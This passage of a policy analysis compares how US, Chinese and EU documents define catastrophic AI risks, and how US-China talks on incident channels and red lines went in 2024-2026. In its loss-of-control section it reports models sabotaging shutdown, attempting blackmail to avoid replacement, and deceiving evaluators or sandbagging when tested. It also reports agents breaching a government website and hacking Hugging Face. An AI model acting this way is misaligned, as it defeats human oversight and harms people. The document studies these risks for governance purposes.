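Protecting model weights is a more promising subject. The American order required companies to report how they guarded the weights of powerful models, and a report by the Chinese company Tencent recommended measures against leaks. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to keep weights away from criminals and terrorists with hacking skills. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that official talks could include a group on this problem. Such protection is irrelevant for models whose weights the developer has already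 published.

The developer still decides most of what happens after a model crosses a cyber threshold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi models had curbed cyber offence. This suggests that at least one Chinese developer treats the danger as a practical matter, but it doesn't show that Moonshot uses the same threshold as OpenAI or Google.

### Loss of control

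Chinese texts have changed most on loss of control. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about self-replication and models that evade human oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States. By September 2026, TC260 was warning about models that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The NIST profile for generative AI still does not list loss of control as a risk.

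The Chinese and American arguments rest partly on the same experiments. CAICT cites the American organisation Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though it was explicitly told to allow it. CAICT also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario in which it faced replacement. Both results come from artificial scenarios and old models, so they are poor estimates of how often current models misbehave. CAICT's use of them shows that Chinese policy researchers take American safety experiments seriously enough to build arguments on them.

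Even so, China and the EU may give loss of control different priority. The state-affiliated think tank described by Concordia AI acknowledged the possibility of losing control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This follows from grading by likelihood and severity, which can give an unlikely catastrophe a low grade. The EU's Code requires developers to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, however unlikely it seems.

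The term "loss of control" also covers very different events. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, reviewed definitions from AI and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A model that disables one shutdown script shouldn't have the same grade as a model that nobody can ever switch off, but documents that use "loss of control" for both obscure the difference.

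There is no accepted test for the most serious cases. Testers can check whether a model copies itself, hides its abilities or ignores a stop command, but a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. CAICT describes several partial remedies from Western research, including disguised tests and monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

The texts prescribe broadly similar responses. TC260 and the EU's Code both call for people to stay in control of models, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. None of them sets a test result at which Chinese and American developers must both stop.

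### What developers have promised

In December 2024, CAICT and an industry alliance issued the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. CAICT reports that 22 companies have signed them, and that 18 companies published accounts of their practices in July 2025. The accounts cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure, transparency and frontier safety research.

These are useful promises, but CAICT's summary mentions no level of capability at which a company must hold back a model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a Seoul summit in May 2024, go further. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments too.

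Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI have written a more specific framework, which they published in 2025. The laboratory's evaluators have applied it to seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems.

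The framework sets two lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that the developer should not tolerate. A model below both lines is in the green zone and is suitable for routine use with monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

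In the first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the evaluators could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. These results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar structure. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold. CAICT cites this version but describes the one from 2023, which had four levels and covered persuasion.

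Other American companies use the same basic method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. In September 2025, Google DeepMind widened the range of risks in its framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company revised the framework again in April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the revision an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

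American frameworks can also give a company wide discretion to release a model. xAI's policy accepts that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, concluded that a bad result might not automatically stop a release. Developers now face more legal pressure, since California requires large ones to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI wrote its newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the California law and the EU's Code.

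### How much testing is public

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found none at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three of the companies it rated that month. A company may test for dangers without publishing a framework, but outsiders can't compare its thresholds with those of other companies or check whether it kept to them.

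Chinese public benchmarks also barely covered catastrophic risk in 2025. CAICT's May update to its safety benchmark tested only for hallucination, or invented answers, as the newsletter ChinAI noted in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models invented answers more than 10% of the time. Hallucination matters to a hospital or a bank but has little bearing on whether a model could help make a pathogen. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

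CAICT describes the lack of agreed safety tests as a problem for the whole industry. Different institutions use different methods, data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. The problem exists within each country as well as between countries, since American companies also set their own thresholds.

Concordia AI comes closest to measuring Chinese and US models in the same way. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models from several countries a risk index for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index rose over one year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early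 and then declined.

An index like this is useful for comparing models, but a 50% rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become 50% more likely. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so some of that rise may come from changes in the tests.

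Chinese developers also appear to be growing more cautious about releases. Concordia AI's September 2026 briefing described a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Staging gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has access.

### Naming, measuring and acting

| Risk | Do they name the same risk? | Do they measure it the same way? | Does the same action follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mostly, though Chinese texts stress the spread of knowledge and American ones the added ability | Rarely; many Chinese tests look for forbidden content, while American tests look for help beyond existing sources | No |
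| Cyberattack | Yes, although California's definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Partly; both sides use simulated attacks, but have no common threshold | No |
| Loss of control | Yes in TC260's framework and SB 53, but the NIST profile omits it | Partly; both sides cite some of the same experiments, but no test covers the worst cases | No, beyond a general demand for human control |

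The Chinese and US governments have officially agreed on the names of some catastrophic risks. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its warning about "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". TC260's later texts add detail to that warning, so Chinese officials have very likely considered these dangers.

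It is mainly researchers who agree on how to measure these risks. The seven areas that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests would look familiar to a safety team at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the two sides could probably exchange test methods for some of them without first agreeing on a scale. They would have to be careful with tests for weapons and cyberattack, because an attacker could learn what to try from a detailed test.

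Agreement is weakest on what action to take, because the organisations with the clearest thresholds have limited power over others. Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot make DeepSeek suspend a model in the red zone, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold does not bind xAI. There is also no official way to convert one scale into another. If OpenAI told a regulator in Beijing that a model had reached "High" for cyber offence, the regulator could not look up the matching level in TC260's framework.

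## US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have met several times since May 2024 to discuss AI risk. None of their announced results uses a risk level, whether one of TC260's five or any other. The closest they come is a few terms, such as "incident" and "major", which are of little use without a threshold.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Closest thing to a threshold |
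|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint text | None |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | One named use |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue | None |
| 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York | First session of the dialogue; US proposal for an alert system | Incidents that could threaten national security |
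| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Formal dialogue and incident channel | "Incidents", undefined |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | "Major" military operations, undefined |

### Geneva and Lima

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments issued separate accounts. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. There was no second round under President Biden.

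Neither China nor the US had an official AI risk scale at the time of the Geneva talks, because TC260 had not yet published its framework and NIST does not define risk levels.

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment resembles one of the EU's bans more than a risk tier, because it covers a single use and needs no ranking. It also leaves a lot out, including AI systems that inform the decision. If an AI system reads radar data and warns a commander that missiles will land in ten minutes, a human still makes the decision, but with little information beyond that warning.

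### A new dialogue under Trump

The next agreement came 18 months later. After the Beijing summit, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, but The Next Web reported that no signed text followed. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to start talks between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

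Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that officials had released few details by 11 July. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event in San Francisco that week that she favoured talks anyway because they let Washington see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities. She also mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities. This argument is reasonable for an American audience, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

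Chinese officials used talks in July to defend training on American models' outputs, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. These talks were apparently not a round of the new dialogue. On 21 July the two governments were still planning their AI meeting for September, which would be the first under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry also counts the September session as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The July contacts were probably preparation, or part of talks on other subjects. No risk scale appears in the reports about them.

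Bessent and He, who are responsible for economic policy, led the September session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The agencies that write risk levels or test models, such as the CAC and CAISI, may have advised them but don't run this channel. That makes a detailed discussion of grading less likely, and it puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs. But trade was where the two governments were already meeting regularly, so the dialogue could start quickly.

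Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### One agreement, two names

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel a few days later in Washington. Each government then published its own text. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, and the Chinese text is item 7 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

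| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
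| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Risk levels | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list of results does not mention this and uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi did not agree to the name, or he did and his foreign ministry does not feel bound to use it.

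The difference has little practical effect at the moment, because the two texts almost certainly cover the same systems. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and three days after the fact sheet came out, Trump signed an order that made the new name official (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Researchers usually use the term for AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If the American text used it that way, the difference could matter a great deal, because that text would cover only future systems, while the Chinese text would also cover today's chatbots and hacking agents.

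The terminology could still cause confusion later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it. A Chinese official reading about the conversation cannot tell whether the leaders meant current models or much stronger future ones. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) put the Chinese translation of the term in quotation marks, as writers do with someone else's word. An agreed sentence stating that both names cover the same systems would solve the problem.

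### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

Experts had already worked on problems of this kind in Track 2 dialogues, talks between people who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, for which participants from both countries developed and compared definitions.

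Technical terms are the easier part of such work, since American and Chinese engineers mean much the same thing by "training data". "Safety" is harder because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". "Human control" is also harder because it could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person can call one off. The two countries define such terms differently because their policies differ, so a better translation does not remove the disagreement.

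Officials do not seem to have used the glossary. Neither September text refers to it or defines any terms, and the two governments did not agree on a name for the technology. Governments can produce a shared glossary. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the US, published an official glossary of nuclear terms, and China led the work.

Brookings continued to discuss the subject in October 2026, when it hosted the event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

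### Why the incident channel needs a threshold

An incident channel lets one government warn the other quickly, but its users need to know what to report. Suppose American companies and agencies record 3,650 AI incidents a year, of which ten could harm China. If Washington reports all of them, Beijing gets ten alerts a day and only one in 365 matters. The officials on duty will soon stop reading carefully. If Washington reports only incidents that have already killed people, it will send hardly any alerts, and a warning about a self-spreading cyberattack will arrive after the attack has spread.

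A useful threshold would therefore have to consider the harm an incident could still do, and whether that harm could reach the other country.

A threshold also affects how each side interprets silence. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company shuts down a hospital network in Texas, and Beijing sends no warning. If Beijing had promised to report agents that escape from tests, the Americans would have some reason to suspect a deliberate attack, although the company might not have noticed the escape yet. Without such a promise, they could infer nothing from the lack of a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, which could make a technical accident look like an attack.

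Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to draw the line. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Neither incident clearly qualifies under the American proposal of 20 September, which was about threats to national security. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because many Chinese developers also publish their models there. The Australian incident would rank very low if officials graded the two purely by damage, but much higher if they treated it as a sign that developers cannot reliably keep their agents within bounds. California's law accounts for this problem by requiring reports of some kinds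 of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt.

China's emergency plan grades cyber incidents on four levels, and the United States uses a scale from 0 to 5, introduced in 2016. Officials could try to match the two scales, but the September texts don't mention either one.

A full common scale may not be necessary. Under the World Health Organization's health regulations, a government must notify the organisation of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Similar criteria for AI would let two countries with different grading systems agree on when to contact each other.

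Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that the two sides should set up contact points, emergency procedures and protocols for classifying incidents. He thinks they can do this before they have strategic trust, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. This seems right for accidents, which neither side wants the other to misread, but it is less convincing for incidents involving a military or intelligence agency, since a warning might reveal a secret programme.

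Agreeing on a threshold would not guarantee that either government would answer the other's calls. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out another gap in the plan, which gives companies no role. Companies will usually be the first to know when a model misbehaves. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, so even with a working line to Beijing, Washington could be unaware of an incident for two weeks.

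The two militaries also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident caused by an AI system on a warship could fall under either the AI line or the military one, so officials would need to decide in advance which to use.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American plans on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, he expected the two sides to:

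- exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release
- exchange ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command"
- set up the direct channel for serious incidents, as they had already agreed.

He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

"Serious" is a step towards a threshold, but Bessent did not define the term. A week later, EconoTimes noted that the public statements had left open who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the November round either. China's summary of the September agreement does not mention testing before release or human command, so these may be American hopes more than agreed topics.

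Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance, which mainly aggregates other outlets' news, reported that the two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

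Bessent gave a more specific account on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said it covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would apply to a ship's gun that shoots down a small drone by itself, and the second probably would not. The agreement may go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but how far depends on what counts as "major", which he didn't define.

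It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. But he did not mention a working session when he described the results, and nobody has published an agenda, participant list or result for one. The leaders' conversation may have been the whole round. If so, it met the September deadline but left the channel without a public threshold or staff.

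### Model outputs, chips and suspicion

The sharpest dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless".

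Washington also wanted this dispute on the agenda. Asia Times reported in July that protecting intellectual property would be a leading subject of the September talks, together with the risks of frontier models. The two subjects are hard to combine because good safety testing involves sharing material that is also useful for training. To show how a model was tested for hacking skills, a developer might hand over thousands of prompts and the model's answers. American officials who believe that Chinese companies steal such answers will not want to share them. Summaries of methods and results would be safer to exchange, but less useful for repeating the tests.

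Chips are the other long-running dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This must look to Beijing like the conduct that TC260's framework lists as a risk. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but it reports no settlement of the chip dispute.

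Each side also suspects the other of using safety arguments to win the AI race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. By the end of the September summit the tone was calmer, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and Chinese leaders in particular seemed keen to cooperate.

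Some American officials also object in principle to anything like a common scale. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him as also rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". This objection probably does not apply to a two-country list of reportable incidents, which would not control anyone's models, but it probably does apply to shared risk tiers that impose duties.

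### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from both countries have agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, a group that included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Chinese colleague Andrew Yao met in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 conferences. The statement has five lines:

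| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattack | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm |
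| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines |

These lines cover all three catastrophic risks on which Chinese and American documents overlap. A red line is simpler than a scale, because a system has either crossed it or not, but several of these lines still require a judgment of degree. The Hugging Face attack was autonomous, so whether it crossed the fourth line depends on how large a loss counts as "serious". The weapons line similarly depends on what counts as "substantially". Testers could settle such questions with agreed measurements, such as how much a model improves beginners' success at planning dangerous laboratory work, but the statement does not include any.

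At a later meeting in Venice, in September 2024, the group called for agreements through which national safety authorities could commit to incident reporting and "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response decided in advance. The American and Chinese governments agreed to have a channel two years later, and would need something close to this for it.

A wider campaign followed in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, Washington and Beijing have not announced any. The closest they have come is the statement on nuclear weapons and the agreement that Bessent described in Shenzhen, both of which restrict how armed forces use AI. The scientists' red lines would also restrict what companies may build. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December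 at the G20 summit in Miami.

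## Whether shared risk terms amount to common ground

American and Chinese documents name many of the same catastrophic risks, but the two governments have no common threshold for acting on them. Some observers think the overlap is enough to begin joint safety work, though some evidence suggests that the two sides use the same words with different aims. Others would use the shared terms only for narrow tasks, such as incident alerts.

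### Three views of the overlap

The case for starting joint work now is that two governments can fear the same disasters without sharing values or a risk scale. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, suggested an official group on protecting model weights. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have already agreed on things no AI system should do by signing the Beijing statement on red lines. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who have already compared tests of AI models' hacking skills will probably understand each other's warnings faster than strangers would.

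*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) provides some of the evidence that governments' aims differ. It finds that the EU, the US and China all assume that someone can assess a system's risk before release, but that Chinese classification depends mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse, while the European model is more concerned with individual rights. Sheehan and Singer likewise call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and don't expect this to change. If American experts helped to improve a test for "high-risk" chatbot answers, and a Chinese regulator then used it to catch chatbots that discuss a protest, the two sides would have used the same term for different purposes. None of these authors opposes talks, but their findings are good reasons for caution about what an agreement on "AI risk" would cover.

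Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues for narrow tasks. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and he doesn't think it has to wait for strategic trust. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, also sees room for cooperation on certain common interests but, unlike Sun, expects substance only after trust has grown. Kyle Chan's proposal for limited technical exchanges is similarly narrow. Narrow tasks are attractive because both sides can tell whether they worked. For example, the two governments can check whether an alert arrived in time even if they define "safety" differently.

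### Treating AI as a threat or as a risk

A theory about how governments present danger supports the more hopeful view. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars argued that an issue becomes a security matter through "securitization", in which someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and an audience accepts this. Morsut and Engen (2023) explain in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* that securitization lets leaders justify urgent measures that go beyond normal politics. A government that treats a rival's AI as a threat to national survival might ban a company within days, without the usual hearings.

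*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) argued that presenting a danger as a risk, which Corry called riskification, is a different process from presenting it as a threat. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy missile, while risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible, such as houses on a flood plain. These conditions cannot be defeated like an enemy, so the response is long-term precaution, such as drains, building rules and insurance. Corry used the concept to re-examine claims that climate change had been turned into a security threat.

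The difference between a threat and a risk could matter when a criminal uses an AI model for a cyberattack. An official who sees a threat looks for the attacker, and perhaps for the country that made the model, while one who sees a risk also looks at unpatched software, weak safeguards and stolen weights. Both countries have these weaknesses and can work on them without agreeing on who the enemy is.

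Corry acknowledges that riskification has its own dangers. Unlike an emergency, which can end, a risk never quite goes away, so the precautions may become permanent.

### Does Chinese grading fit riskification?

In its methods, Chinese grading fits Corry's description quite well.

| Feature | Securitization | Riskification | Chinese grading of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | An identified threat | Conditions that make harm possible | Mostly a system's setting, intelligence and scale |
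| Timing | Urgent | Long-term | Standards and yearly revisions of TC260's framework |
| Response | Exceptional measures | Routine precaution | Tests, filings and measures meant to match the level |
| Thing protected | Something whose survival is at stake | Something that needs to become more resilient | The public's rights, national security and humanity |

The approaches overlap less in what their rules protect. China's public-opinion test concerns political influence, and its older protection scheme caps private harm at level 2. TC260's complaint about export controls is also closer to an accusation against an adversary than a description of a risk.

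Chinese leaders present AI as a security matter. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government does this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces this framing to historical anxiety about technology and the needs of regime security, and warns that it could turn China inward and damage its AI industry. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success raised fears about ideological security and about falling behind, and that China's generative AI rules responded to both.

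However, routine risk management and state security are compatible. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compare an American system for detecting network intrusions with parts of Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism programme. They describe calculating and profiling risk as the default way of governing security, and say this itself produces "subjects of insecurity". A teacher who refers a pupil to Prevent because of a list of warning signs is following a routine procedure, but the pupil may still come under suspicion. Similarly, filing a chatbot with the CAC is routine for a Chinese company, even though the filing requirement is partly meant to protect the party's hold on public opinion.

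Chinese grading therefore uses the method of riskification, and one of the things it protects is the state's own security. This weakens the hopeful argument, because a shared method doesn't show that two governments want to protect the same thing. The problem is much smaller for catastrophic risks than for content. A pathogen would threaten the Communist Party and the American public alike. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. Beijing may want to prevent that even if Washington dislikes its reasons.

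The American side is mixed too. NIST's framework is almost entirely about managing risks rather than countering an enemy, but Washington treats Chinese AI as a threat in its chip controls and its talk of a race. Each government tends to manage its own AI as a risk and regard the other's as a threat. Joint work is easiest on weaknesses that both governments find in their own AI.

### Qi Haotian's theory of competition and cooperation

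Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at Peking University, makes a more specific prediction in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). He argues that countries both compete and cooperate on AI, and that their behaviour depends on the level of the risk and how easily people can identify it, for example through tests, audits or monitoring. By level he mainly means how bad the consequences could be. He leaves out probability because he thinks it overlaps with how easily the risk can be identified.

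| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulatory control, or "negative cooperation": AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development, or "positive cooperation": smart factories and farming |
| **Harder to identify** | Race and confrontation: AI in cyber conflict, autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: AI's energy use, entertainment |

"Negative cooperation" means working together to avoid a disaster, without seeking a larger partnership. Qi's main example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. China and the US were rivals, but both could see what might go wrong. He contrasts this with AI for cyberattack and defence, where neither side can easily judge the other's abilities or intentions, so each builds up its own abilities.

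Qi also considers cases where two sides rate the same risk differently. If the risk is easy to identify, the side that rates it lower wants to cooperate while the other takes precautions, and common rules become harder to write. His example is data protection, which he says China and the EU rate as a higher risk than the United States does. An EU court struck down a transatlantic data agreement in 2020, and a replacement came only after the United States strengthened its protections. If the risk is hard to identify, different ratings lead to unequal security measures and more friction, as he fears will happen between the United States and Russia over autonomous weapons.

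The theory makes testing unusually important for catastrophic AI risks. Qi expects relationships to change as technology and evidence improve, so a danger that goes from hard to easy to identify could also shift from confrontation to control. Cyberattack may already be making this shift. Testers can measure hacking ability in simulated attacks, and Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026. The shift is harder for loss of control because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

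The theory is difficult to test, though. Qi chose his cases because they were typical of each type, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. And if two countries unexpectedly cooperate, someone can always say afterwards that the risk must have become easier to identify. A fair test would need to measure how identifiable the risk was before the talks. Qi's account of confrontation between China and the United States also deals almost entirely with American conduct, so it explains little about why Chinese conduct alarms Washington.

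Even the risk levels are open to argument. Qi puts biased hiring software among the lower risks because better procedures can limit the harm, while the EU puts it in the high-risk tier. His theory is most useful for its advice that governments should look for dangers that are both grave and easy to demonstrate. They can start with those without trusting each other.

### The nuclear glossary

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have already tried to build common ground from shared terms by producing a joint glossary. According to the National Academies, it grew out of a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms that American and Chinese experts published in 2008. In a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the five governments said they expected a common vocabulary to make their consultations more efficient.

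China led the P5 project to compile a glossary of nuclear terms. Berger and Chalmers report in *The Art of the Possible* (2014) that the governments started with more than 2,000 proposed terms and had cut them to a shortlist of 200–300 by early 2013. Agreeing on definitions was harder, and disputes over substance put the work behind schedule. The resulting *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (P5 Working Group, 2015) contains 227 terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian. It has no legal status and commits no country to anything.

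Campaigners and diplomats from other countries were unimpressed. *Nuclear Weapons and the Language of “Power”* (2015), published in the partisan online magazine Dissident Voice, quotes a joke that five years of work had established that underground tests take place underground. International Policy Digest (2015) complains that the five had succeeded only on a subject of little urgency to countries without nuclear weapons.

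The joke is a little unfair, because the glossary also defines a "decoupled" explosion, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. A country could hide a test this way, so negotiators on a test ban need to mean the same thing by the term. Before the glossary was published, Berger and Chalmers proposed the better standard of whether it would settle terms that no other glossary had settled and include terms useful for disarmament, such as "nuclear warhead" and "strategic missile". The 2015 section on nuclear weapons has no entry for either, although it defines launchers and several parts of a weapon.

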